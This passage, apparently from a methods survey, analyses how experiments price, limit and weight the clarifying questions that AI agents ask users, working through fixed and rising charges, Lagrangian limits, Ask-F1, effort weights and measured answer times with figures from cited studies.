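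These are fairly small models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and each type of failure had only 35 or 36 test episodes. The largest current models may handle prices better. But an experimenter can't assume that writing a price into the prompt changes an agent's behavior until someone has tested that agent. If it doesn't, the agent loses points for questions it chose without regard to their price.

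Dong and colleagues have program code do the subtraction, which is more dependable, but the effect of a price increase still varies by model. When they raised the price from 0.01 to 0.05, their agent's questions per animal game fell by half with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 8.48 to 4.20, but by only 3% with GPT-4.1, from 11.80 to 11.46. A model that assigns a high value to nearly every question will keep asking after a fivefold price increase.

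An agent can also learn a price per question during training, but it then applies that price in every later setting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that methods for training models to ask clarifying questions typically assume a fixed cost to the user. Their own agent calculates the value of each question as it works, so a user can change the cost without retraining the agent.

### Whether the tenth question should cost the same as the first

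The best argument for a linear price is that a reader who knows the average reward and the average number of questions can check the result and recompute it at another price, as the 6.4 and 55 above show. A more complicated charge would need more data and more assumptions. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that measuring mental effort accurately is an unsolved research problem, and that a speculative model of it would obscure the basic trade-off. They add that their method works with any cost function and that studies of real users should refine it.

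The argument against a fixed price is that people may mind the tenth interruption more than the first. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), on robots that learn a person's preferences, allows for this by letting the cost of a question depend on how many similar questions the person has already seen.

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) went further in *To Ask or Not To Ask* by collecting ratings from people. Their robot picks up food for someone who can't eat unaided, and it can ask that person how to handle an unfamiliar item. In an online study, 106 participants answered questions from a pretend robot every minute or two and rated the workload after each one. In some conditions they were also doing another task. The participants included 14 people with mobility limitations and three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts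 workload from the type, difficulty and timing of earlier questions, so the charge for asking again depends on those questions.

This supports a price that changes over time, but it doesn't establish that the price should rise with each question. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their model's predictions aren't always intuitive, partly because the model can give more weight to older questions. Their simulations suggest that whose workload sets the price may matter more. They scored each method on task success (70%) and change in workload (30%). With workload predictions based on people without limitations, a robot that always asked scored 0.591, against 0.354 for an autonomous one. With predictions based on the participants with real or simulated limitations, the scores were 0.359 and 0.354, so asking had almost no advantage. The two groups' average ratings had differed only slightly,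 0.40 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulation used three random seeds, so the size of the change is uncertain.

In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) raise the price with each question instead of fixing it. They train an agent that corrects health misinformation and can question a simulated user about their beliefs before replying. The charge for the next question is a constant multiplied by the number of questions already asked, so each question needs a higher expected benefit than the last to be worth asking.

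For this charge, they cite Dong and colleagues, whose algorithm requires each new question to be worth more than its own fixed price. In discussing limitations, however, Dong and colleagues replace the price of one question with the cost of the whole conversation. An agent that followed that version would count its earlier questions again at every step, so the charge would rise with each question. Anyone who builds such an agent should check which amount the code subtracts.

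Another alternative is to multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) studies robots that search for an object and can ask questions about it. It multiplies the score for a successful search by a discount factor that shrinks exponentially with each question. Each question then takes the same fraction of the remaining reward whether a success is worth 1 or 10, which removes the hidden-unit problem. But the penalty for a question is also ten times as large when the task is worth ten times as much, which is hard to defend if the interruption is the same. A failed search scores zero however many questions the robot asked, so questions in failed searches carry no penalty.

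The table compares the three kinds of charge for a solved task worth 1, using illustrative constants. The fixed price is 0.05, the rising price is 0.01 times the number of questions already asked, and the exponential discount has a weight of 0.05 per question.

| Charge | First question | Fifth question | Tenth question | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
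| Rising price | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Exponential discount | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.39 |

The totals are similar, but the tenth question is the most expensive under the rising price and the cheapest under the exponential discount. The exponential discount is a poor choice for an experimenter who worries about wearing people out, because the price falls with each additional question.

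The choice between a fixed and a rising price can also change which agent wins. Suppose one agent asks four questions in every task, while another asks eight in half the tasks and none in the rest. Both average four, so a fixed price of 0.05 charges each 0.20 per task. The rising price charges the first agent an average of 0.06 per task and the second 0.14. If the second agent earned 0.05 more reward per task, it would win under the fixed price and lose under the rising one. Readers can't see this difference from the average number of questions, so a published experiment should give the number in each task.

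How an experiment charges for questions sometimes hardly matters. In a household planning test called ADAPT, the agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The agent would therefore score higher at any fixed price per question, including zero.

A very low price can also make the shape of the charge irrelevant. Song and colleagues' charge lowered the scores of methods that used all five turns of a conversation by only about 0.01. With Llama 3.1 on their main dataset, their agent scored 0.72 for quality and used 3.56 turns, while a confidence rule scored 0.69 and used 1.26. Dividing the difference in quality by the difference in turns gives a break-even price of about 0.013 per turn, several times what they charged. Above that price, the confidence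 rule would have outscored the agent.

Even if it counts every question correctly, a fixed price charges the same for a long question as for a short one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports total interaction time as well as the number of questions. The study trained an assistant to ask people about an image before generating it, and tested it in 456 sessions with 76 participants. Compared with the untrained version, it helped them match reference images more closely, with fewer questions and less total interaction time. A fixed price would reflect only the drop in questions, but it would still favor the better assistant here because the time fell too.

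## Limiting or scoring questions without a stated price

Many experimenters would rather not choose a fixed price for questions. Some instead limit how many questions the agent may ask, and others combine its questions and successes into a single score. Both methods still trade questions against reward, so each implies a price, which a reader can often work out.

### What a hard limit charges

A hard limit of three makes the first three questions free and the fourth unobtainable. How much reward the agent loses depends on what the fourth question would have been worth. In this invented example, each further question adds the amount shown to the agent's expected reward:

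| | First question | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hard task | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With a limit of two questions per task, the agent asks the second question in the easy task because asking carries no penalty, and gains 0.04. It can't ask the third question in the hard task, which would have added 0.20. The four questions it asks add 0.84 in total.

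In the customer-service experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt states the limit on questions and a program enforces it. If a support agent tries to ask another question after reaching the limit, it receives a notice to proceed with what it knows. If it persists, it gets a fixed reply that the customer has no time for more questions, and the simulated human never sees the request.

A hard limit gives no credit for unused questions. Zhang and colleagues also built an agent that checks each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers before asking it. Under the same limits, this agent sent 10.9% fewer optional messages than the ordinary one and earned 0.8 points less reward on a scale of 0 to 100. It therefore scores lower on reward alone, but would score higher if each message carried a penalty above about 0.05.

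Limits make it easier to compare how well agents choose their questions. In a follow-up with three GPT models, the researchers added an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule to agents working under the same limits. The agents sent about as many messages as before but earned 4.5 points less, so the rule picked worse questions. The adapted rule valued a question by how much it would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation and ignored the reward at stake, so this result doesn't count against the original method.

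### A limit on the average

An experimenter can instead limit the average number of questions across tasks, which lets the agent ask fewer questions on easy tasks and more on hard ones. In the example above, an average of two per task allows four questions in total. The agent does best by asking one in the easy task and three in the hard one, which adds 1.00 instead of 0.84. A price of 0.15 per question would lead the agent to ask the same four questions, because each is worth at least 0.20 and the others are worth at most 0.10.

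The link between an average limit and a price holds more generally. To get the highest average reward R while keeping the average number of questions q at or below a limit d, the standard method maximizes

R − λ × (q − d)

Here λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that the method adjusts until the agent meets the limit. The agent's choices don't affect λ × d, so maximizing this expression is the same as maximizing R − λ × q, which is the net utility formula with λ as the price. If the agent would stay under the limit anyway, λ is zero and questions carry no penalty. The method therefore finds the price from the limit the experimenter chooses. A limit such as "one question every two tasks" is easier to picture than a price of 0.15, but it doesn't show how much reward the agent gave up to stay within it.

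Rajput and Vogelstein trained their coding model this way, using a method called PPO-Lagrangian. After every batch of 32 practice problems, the procedure updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (average questions in the batch − limit)

If a batch averages 0.9 questions and the limit is 0.5, λ rises by 0.04. If the average is under the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. The researchers trained models at seven limits between 0 and 2 questions per problem and tested them on 417 other problems. The table shows results for the three limits at which they trained two models each. Accuracy is the average share of a problem's tests that the code passes.

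| Limit on the average | Questions per problem in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no limit | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a limit of 0.5, the trained models were about as accurate as the untrained one and asked half as many questions. With a limit of 0.75, both trained models were more accurate than the untrained one and still asked fewer questions. At limits above 1.0, λ stayed near zero and accuracy did not rise further. Models trained with a limit of 0.5 or 0.75 also asked more questions on problems with two or three defects than on problems with one, which the limit allows because it applies to the average.

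The limit applies only during training, so the model can ask any number of questions in the test. The model trained with a limit of 0.25 asked 0.42 questions per problem in the test, and the one trained with a limit of zero still asked questions. An average limit therefore doesn't guarantee how many questions a person will have to answer.

Comparing the trained models with the untrained one also overstates what the limit achieved, because training improved the code as well as the questions. The models trained with limits of 1.5 and 2 were under no pressure to ask less, and they beat the untrained model too. In one of the paper's examples, a function has to compute the area of a triangle from a side and its "high". The untrained model asks whether "high" means the height, is told that it does, and submits the bare expression `0.5 * a * h`. A trained model submits a working function without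 asking. The untrained model failed because it didn't write a function, not because it asked a question, though Rajput and Vogelstein present the example as a case of fewer questions and higher accuracy.

Comparing the trained models with each other is fairer. Averaged over both runs, raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.75 adds about 5 points of accuracy for 0.30 more questions per problem, a break-even price of about 0.18. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.0 adds less than 2 points for 0.22 more questions, a break-even price of about 0.08. These prices are rough because the two runs at 0.5 differ by 3.6 points. Rajput and Vogelstein conclude that beyond some limit the "friction cost" of another question outweighs its benefit, but they found only that accuracy stopped rising and didn't measure a friction cost.

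Their λ can't be read directly as a price either. Before combining the reward signal with the question signal, the training procedure rescales both to have the same spread. To convert λ into units of reward, the reader would need both original spreads:

price = λ × (spread of the reward signal / spread of the question signal)

If the spreads were 0.4 and 0.8, a λ of 1 would mean a price of 0.5. The spreads change from batch to batch, so the same λ can mean different prices during training.

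### What hard limits cost in customer service

The table gives the average rewards of Zhang and colleagues' eight models over all 382 test tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100. The fourth column shows each reward as a share of the 49.4 points earned with no limit. The last column counts only the 14.0 points that optional questions add.

| Limit on optional messages | Reward | Loss | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
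|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 46.6 | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |
| Two | 45.4 | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| One | 42.3 | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| Zero | 35.4 | 14.0 | 72% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports that limits of one to three questions keep 86–94% of the reward. This understates the effect of the limits, because agents that ask no optional questions still keep 72%. A limit of one removes about half of the reward gained by asking, as the researchers also point out in the main text.

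Even the figures in the last column may be too high, because the researchers set the limit to zero without tuning the agents to work without questions. If a tuned version scored 40 instead of 35.4, asking would add only 9.4 points, and a limit of one would keep 2.3 of them, or 24%.

The averages also combine very different tasks. In the shopping tasks, a limit of one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, partly because the agents seldom asked more than once or twice and could ask about several requirements in one message. In the three support domains, the same limit kept between 20% and 35%, so the 49% average would overstate how much of the gain an airline would keep.

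Stating a limit can encourage questions. On the shopping tasks, agents with a limit of three incurred a 10% higher charge for optional messages, including surcharges, than agents with no limit. With the limit, Llama 4 Maverick sent 0.36 more messages per session and earned 3.3 more points. Enforcing a limit can only block questions, so mentioning it in the prompt must have caused the extra ones. Across all four domains, a prompt that only told agents to ask sparingly cut the charge by 16% and reward by 2.4 points, while the limit of three cut them by 36% and 2.8 points.

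The same limit also affects some models far more than others. With a limit of three questions, GPT-6-Astra lost 0.1 points and Grok 4.3 lost 7.8. Grok 4.3 led GPT-5.4 by 57.0 to 53.4 without a limit, but with one they were nearly level, at 49.2 and 49.5. The limited scores alone therefore don't show that Grok 4.3 does better when it can ask more.

How much a limit lowers an agent's score also depends on the simulated human. In a smaller test on 60 support tasks, limiting GPT-6-Astra to one question lowered its score by 20 points when the simulated customer was told to give details only on request. With the benchmarks' original customer instructions, the agent needed less help and its score fell by only 2.5 points.

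### When more questions lower success

Raising the limit on questions doesn't always raise the success rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (June 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues tested an agent on retail and airline tasks with vague requests. A second model monitored the results of the agent's actions and decided when to ask the simulated customer a question. As the researchers raised the limit on these questions from zero, the average success rate rose from about 15% to more than 21%, then leveled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks.

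Deng and colleagues blame redundant exchanges that clutter the conversation and distract the agent. The step counts are consistent with this explanation. The average task took 23.6 steps at a limit of 16 questions and as many as 25.1 at higher limits, with no gain in success. Where success falls, the extra questions would not be worth asking even if they carried no penalty.

The evidence for a real decline is thin, since there were only 50 airline tasks and each one changes the success rate by 2 points. The agent was also weak, failing nearly four in five tasks at its best, and a stronger one might handle a long conversation better. Still, testing a gated configuration at only one generous limit could understate what it can do, and trying several limits would reveal this.

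### The price inside Ask-F1

Some benchmarks score the questions themselves. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 software and database tasks. Experts added three to five "blockers" to each task, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can't work out alone. A language model plays the person, giving the stored answer if a question targets a blocker and replying "irrelevant question" otherwise. The agent needs every answer to solve the task. The four models in the main experiment solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask.

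The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is low whenever either is low.

The score contains no stated price, but a little algebra brings one out. Let n be the number of questions, B the number of blockers and H the number of blockers resolved. If each useful question resolves one blocker, precision is H/n and recall is H/B, so

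Ask-F1 = 2 × (H/n) × (H/B) / (H/n + H/B) = 2H / (n + B)

Trinh and colleagues give an example in which an agent resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions and scores 14.5%, which matches the formula's 8/55. The formula also comes within 0.3 points of the benchmark's published scores for all four models on both kinds of task. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions in an average database task and resolved 61.2% of the 3.99 blockers. The formula gives 57.5%, exactly the published score.

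A useless question increases n without changing H. The table shows how much one more lowers the score of an agent that has resolved four of five blockers.

| Questions so far | Ask-F1 | Cost of one more useless question | Chance of success that justifies another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.073 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 27% |
| 20 | 0.320 | 0.012 | 16% |
| 50 | 0.145 | 0.003 | 7% |

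The sixth question lowers the score over 25 times as much as the fifty-first, although the person probably finds the fifty-first more annoying. The last column follows from the same formula. Another question raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than H/(n + B), half the current score. An agent whose questions have mostly resolved blockers should therefore be selective, while one that has already wasted dozens of questions should keep asking even at a 10% chance of resolving a new blocker. An agent that has resolved nothing scores zero, so further useless questions can't lower its score. Trinh and colleagues say the score prevents agents from gaining by spamming the person with questions. Spamming does lead to a low score, but an agent that has already started has little reason to stop.

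Ask-F1 also leaves out whether the agent solved the task. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models (29.9%) but the highest success rate (9.4%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest Ask-F1 (41.1%) but solved 5.3% of the tasks. Claude asked 4.7 questions per task and Gemini asked 2.7, so Claude solved 4.1 percentage points more of the tasks and asked two more questions on each. Ask-F1 ranks Gemini first whatever a question costs, but Claude is the better choice if a question costs less than about 0.02 of a solved task, or less than a third of that if the person has to answer in all three attempts.

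When Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, they replaced Ask-F1 with a simpler reward. Each question that targets a new blocker earns 0.3, each irrelevant or repeated one loses 0.1, and at the end the agent also earns the share of blockers it found. In a task with five blockers, a useful question is worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so asking raises the expected reward when the chance of success is above 0.1/0.6, or 17%. This threshold doesn't change with the number of questions already asked. Training with this reward improved both precision and recall on new tasks, but the reward encourages an agent that has already asked five well-chosen questions to ask a sixth that Ask-F1 would discourage. It also rewards every useful question as though answering took the person no effort.

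### Gain per question

LHAW, by Pu and colleagues, divides the improvement by the number of questions, which seems a natural way to measure whether an agent asks efficiently. It describes models with a high gain per question as getting more value from each one.

The gain per question depends on how many times each task is run, because the denominator is the total number of questions across all runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, the simulated human raised the success rate by 32.0 percentage points, and dividing that by the 186 questions mentioned earlier gives the published ratio of 0.17. If the researchers had run each task six times instead of three, the model would have asked about twice as many questions for the same improvement, and the ratio would have halved. Ratios from experiments with different numbers of runs are therefore comparable only after dividing each question total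 by the number of runs.

The highest ratio in the paper, 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro on office tasks from the benchmark TheAgentCompany, doesn't fit the same denominator. The model asked questions in 18% of 255 runs and averaged 1.06 questions in each of those, for a total of about 49. Dividing its 4.8-point improvement by 49 gives a ratio of about 0.10.

Even with the right denominator, a ratio can favor the worse agent. Suppose one agent gains 10 points by asking one question per task, while another gains 24 points by asking four. The first gains 10 points per question and the second only 6. At a price of p points per question, the second is better when

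24 − 4p > 10 − p

which holds for any price below 4.67 points. At a price of 2, for example, the second agent nets 16 points and the first nets 8. The ratio favors an agent that asks its single best question and stops, even if the next three were well worth asking.

The same thing happens in Pu and colleagues' experiment, which added notes about how busy the user was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 16.7 points of partial credit from 124 questions when told that the user was very busy, and 25.6 points from 266 questions when told that the user was sitting there waiting. The published ratios, 0.13 and 0.09, favor the busy-user version. But the waiting-user version earned 8.9 more points for 0.47 more questions per run, so it is better at any price below about 0.19 of a task per question. The version with no note also has a published ratio of 0.13, but it gained 6.6 more points than the busy-user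 version and is better than that version at any price below about 0.32.

Multiplying the ratio by the number of runs gives the break-even price of a question, in percentage points, compared with an agent that has no user. A higher ratio means that questions could have a higher price before the agent would do better without them. But the ratio doesn't show which version is best at the price the user actually faces.

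The ratio is also unstable when a model asks few questions. On the software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash earned 7.0 points more partial credit when the tool for asking was available, yet it never used the tool, so most of that difference is probably variation between runs. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.9 points and asked about 33 questions, which gives it the highest partial-credit ratio in the paper, 0.15. Its gain was smaller than the one Gemini 3 Flash made without asking anything, so it is weak evidence that the questions helped.

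## Weighting questions by effort and measured time

Question limits, Ask-F1 and gain per question don't account for how much work an answer takes. A customer can say in a few seconds which of two shirts they are returning, but to give the batch number on the label, they have to go and find the shirt. Effort weights give the batch number question a larger penalty, but the experimenter has to decide how much larger. The weights can come from trial and error, from a language model's ratings or from timing real people.

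### Three classes of effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, built a test environment called UserVille for software and research tasks. A language model rewrites each request as a vague one, which cuts the average software request from 194 words to 11. The simulated human keeps the full request and sorts each of the agent's questions into one of three classes:

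- Low effort: the full request contains the answer.
- Medium effort: it doesn't, so the user thinks about the question and then replies "I don't know".
- High effort: the user would have to do extra work to answer, such as reading documentation or searching the code.

During training, each medium-effort question subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward and each high-effort question subtracts 0.5, so two high-effort questions cancel the reward for a fully solved task. Low-effort questions subtract nothing. If the agent asks only low-effort questions, it receives a single bonus of 0.05, however many it asks.

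UserVille also varies the penalty by user. If a simulated user dislikes questions, the agent loses 1, the value of a whole task, for asking any at all. If a user wants at least three rounds of questions, the agent loses 1 for each round short of three.

The training procedure limits the total reward to between 0 and 1, so how much a question changes the reward depends on how well the run is going. A failed run already at 0 loses nothing more by asking another difficult question. A fully solved run with no penalties is already at 1, so the bonus adds nothing.

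Sun and colleagues tested the penalties and the bonus in a preliminary experiment:

| Training reward | Questions asked | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed most of the poor questions, but 1.67 of the 3.84 questions removed were good. Adding the bonus brought back only 0.30 of those 1.67. The comparison doesn't include task success, so it can't show whether the agent needed the good questions it stopped asking.

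The researchers say they chose the numbers empirically, to balance how much the agent asks and to stop it from exploiting the reward. The numbers are settings that produced the desired behavior, not estimates of anyone's work. In training, the penalty for a high-effort question is five times the penalty for a medium-effort one, but nobody measured whether it takes a person five times as long to answer. An experimenter who copies the 0.5 into a net utility formula needs a separate reason to think it reflects human effort.

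### When a wrong answer counts as effort

To evaluate the trained agents, Sun and colleagues replace these numbers with a yes-or-no measure. A session passes if none of its questions requires more than low effort, so ten easy questions score the same as one. A session also fails if the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything. The researchers count this as high effort because the user has to find and correct the mistake.

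That reasoning is sound but incomplete. If the agent asks an easy question and still gets the task wrong, the user has to make the same repair, yet that session passes.

| What the agent does | Task solved | Effort score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | Yes | 1 |
| Asks nothing | No | 0 |
| Asks one easy question | Yes | 1 |
| Asks one easy question | No | 1 |
| Asks ten easy questions | No | 1 |

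The first row assumes that a session with no questions counts as low effort, as the definition implies.

Suppose an autonomous and a gated configuration each solve half of the tasks. The autonomous one scores 50% on effort, but the gated one scores 100% if it asks one easy question on every task, even if the answers never change what it does. A neutral rule would count the repair after every wrong answer, or leave repairs out for both configurations.

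The measure strongly affects the paper's main comparison, which averages task success, effort and adherence to the user's preferences. The trained agent averages 62.0 and GPT-5 averages 40.4. On task success alone, the agent leads by 0.4 points in software and 4.1 in research, which together account for less than one point of the 21.6-point gap. Nearly all of the gap comes from how the agent asked its questions, as judged by these rules.

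The effort score also depends on which model plays the user, because that model classifies the questions. With GPT-5-Nano as the user, the trained agent passed 75.6% of the software sessions. With GPT-5, it passed 89.5%, although its task score rose only from 56.3 to 58.1. Sun and colleagues describe the variation between simulated users as slight, but that is true only of the task score. Some of the difference in effort scores may arise because GPT-5 gives better replies, which would lead the agent to ask different follow-up questions. Having one fixed model classify the questions in every transcript would separate this effect from differences in classification.

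The researchers then asked 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents on real software faults. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. However, it asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, though it had asked almost none in simulated training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort. Participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, so users without this information would probably have found the questions even harder.

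### Surcharges for hard and needless questions

Zhang and colleagues use a continuous scale instead of classes. Each optional message costs one unit, plus a surcharge if it is hard to read and another if it wasn't worth asking:

cost = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

A language model supplies both ratings. Readability, from 0 to 20, reflects whether the message is short and free of jargon, makes its purpose clear and contains only one request. Value, from 0 to 10, is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent's tools can't find it, the task requires it and the user can provide it. The judging model is given the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose points if its answer turns out to be useless.

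A message rated 16 for readability and 8 for value costs

1 + (1 − 16/20) + (1 − 8/10) = 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units

At the researchers' illustrative rate of 0.03 per unit, this message reduces the task reward by 0.042. The best possible message counts as 1 unit and the worst as 3, so the largest deduction for a message is three times the smallest.

That range is narrow because the formula doesn't measure how long an answer takes. The readability criterion called "answer effort" covers only whether the user can answer without decoding jargon. The formula could charge little more than one unit for a clear and necessary question that sends someone to search the code for twenty minutes. UserVille would put the same question in the class with its highest charge.

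The value surcharge also overlaps with the task reward. A needless question already fails to raise the reward, and the surcharge penalizes it again. The extra penalty makes sense only if people find a needless question more tiring than a useful one of the same length.

### What the human check supports

Zhang and colleagues tested this by having two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and choose the more tiring one in each pair. In the 60 pairs where the agent asked the same number of questions in both conversations, the annotators chose the one with the higher cost 75.0% of the time, excluding ties (95% interval: 64.5% to 84.9%). A simple count can't distinguish the conversations in these pairs, so the surcharges capture something that the count misses.

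Most of that comes from the value rating, which on its own matched 73.6% of the annotators' choices. Reading effort alone matched 57.3% and the number of words in the questions 56.7%, neither clearly better than guessing. Reading effort may still matter, since the paired conversations hardly differed in it. Their median gap was 0.10 units for reading effort, compared with 0.70 for value.

The agreement would probably be lower for pairs chosen at random, since the researchers selected equal-count pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit. The annotators also read finished transcripts instead of answering questions themselves.

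A more basic limit is that the test only checks which of two conversations is worse. When both have the same number of questions, multiplying both surcharges by ten leaves their order unchanged, and the agreement would still be 75%. So the result can't show whether a needless question should be weighted twice or ten times as heavily as a good one. It also doesn't convert units into minutes or money, and Zhang and colleagues say their weights don't measure time.

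In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. The annotators found that conversation's questions more burdensome 90.8% of the time, but they found the conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. Much of what makes a conversation tiring must therefore come from something other than the questions.

The choice of judging model also matters. The original judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with annotators on 90.0% of comparisons of question value, while Grok 4.6 agreed on 76.9%. Their average ratings for the same 1,989 questions give similar charges, 1.49 units per question for the original judge and 1.58 for Grok, so changing the judge would hardly affect an average charge. It might affect a comparison between agents, because the original judge favored the readability of messages from OpenAI's models more strongly than the annotators did. This is a greater problem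 when comparing models from different companies than when comparing gated and autonomous configurations of the same model.

Weighting questions often changes a comparison very little. When Zhang and colleagues' agent checked its questions against earlier answers, the number of messages fell by 10.9% and their weighted cost by 12.7%. Counting messages would have led to much the same conclusion, because the average cost per message fell only from 1.47 to 1.45 units. Weighting made more difference for Grok 4.6 on telecom tasks with a one-message limit, where the same check saved 17.4% of messages but only 8.1% of the weighted cost.

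### Counting words and tokens

A cheaper method is to count words, which requires no judge. In the question-answering test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the user sets one budget for the words they are willing to read in a message and another for the words they are willing to write. Words within the budget are free, and the charge then rises steadily:

charge = (words over the reading budget / reading budget) + (words over the writing budget / writing budget)

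With budgets of 100 words for reading and 50 for writing, a 60-word question that needs a 75-word answer carries a charge of 25/50, or 0.5. A 90-word question with a 45-word answer carries no charge. Ten short questions also carry no charge, because the budgets apply to each message separately. The same is true of the question about the batch number, although its one-word answer takes several minutes to find.

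This charge guides the agent's decisions, so the agent has to predict how long an answer will be before asking for it. The researchers instead evaluate the results by counting the questions and corrections in each conversation. In their data, a word budget controls that count only loosely. When they raised the budgets from 100 and 50 words to 400 and 200, an agent using Llama 3.1 8B asked 5.57 questions per conversation instead of 1.94. The quality of its answers rose from 0.537 to 0.553 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra question therefore added about 0.004 to quality on average, and a user who minds a question more than that is better off with the smaller budgets.

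Counting the assistant's tokens is even simpler, but it measures the assistant's output instead of the human's effort. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 1 point for identifying what an ambiguous request means, then subtracts a small amount for every token the agent produces and further penalties for faults such as asking about something irrelevant. The simulated human's tokens don't affect the score, so a question that calls for a long explanation is penalized no more than an equally long question that calls for a yes or no.

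The effect appears in the published rankings. GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both identified the right meaning in about 77% of conversations. GPT-5 Mini needed fewer rounds of questions and had lower penalties, but it produced more tokens and ranked below Llama 4 Maverick.

| | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Right meaning identified | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Rounds of questions | 1.18 | 1.63 |
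| Token charge | 0.184 | 0.139 |
| Other penalties | 0.041 | 0.071 |
| Final score | 0.550 | 0.565 |

Replacing the token charge with any fixed price per question round, including zero, would reverse this order.

A token charge applies even when an autonomous configuration leaves the user alone. The model K2-V2 averaged only 0.002 rounds of questions per conversation but was charged 0.178, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 rounds and was charged 0.113. K2-V2's exact charge is uncertain because its published components don't add up to its published score. Tokens are a reasonable basis for the cost of running the model, but an experimenter who includes that cost should charge both configurations for it and keep it separate from the charge for the person's time.

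### Timing people

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Labels* how to combine a simulated human with measured times. Their program learns to tell positive words from negative ones by asking a person for help. It can ask the person to label one word, to pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or to rank all four and mark where the positive ones end.

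The researchers timed crowdworkers to estimate how long each kind of request takes. They then simulated people whose answers followed existing human ratings of the words, and counted how many requests the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per request by the number of requests gives the total time.

| Request | Seconds per answer | Requests needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
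| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

If every request counted equally, ranking would be by far the most efficient method. Measured by time, picking one word is slightly more efficient, because a ranking takes over two and a half times as long. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also had the program choose requests by expected information per second, which cut the total time by more than 57% compared with asking only for labels.

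The times can serve as effort weights. If labeling a word has a weight of 1, picking one from four has a weight of 1.5 and ranking four has a weight of 4. Longer lists widen the gap, because each additional word adds about 0.6 seconds to picking and 4.4 seconds to ranking. An agent that offers a customer several options should therefore ask for the best one unless it needs the full order.

These ratios are more likely to carry over to other experiments than the times in seconds. The crowdworkers answered one simple request after another, with nothing else to do, whereas someone an agent interrupts also has to recall what the task was about and then return to their own work.

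An experimenter can get more relevant times by taking a sample of questions from the simulated conversations and putting them to people who would plausibly know the answers. The clock should run from when the person opens the message until they send a reply, since time the message spends unread is part of the delay cost. The average for each type of question then gives the person's total time:

person's time per task = sum over question types of (number asked × average time to answer)

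The mean is the right average here, even though a few slow answers can pull it up. If nine answers take 10 seconds each and the tenth takes 10 minutes, the median is 10 seconds, but the person has spent over 11 minutes answering. The mean, 69 seconds, includes all of that time.

### Converting time into reward

To subtract a person's time from the task reward, the experimenter needs a wage and a value for a solved task:

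price per question = (minutes per answer × wage per minute) / value of a solved task

Sun and colleagues paid their participants about $30 an hour, and Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned the same, which is 50 cents a minute. If an answer takes 30 seconds, it costs 25 cents. For a task worth $5, the price is

0.25 / 5 = 0.05

For a task worth $50, the deduction for the same answer is only 0.005. A benchmark that gives both tasks a reward of 1 should therefore deduct a different amount per question in each.

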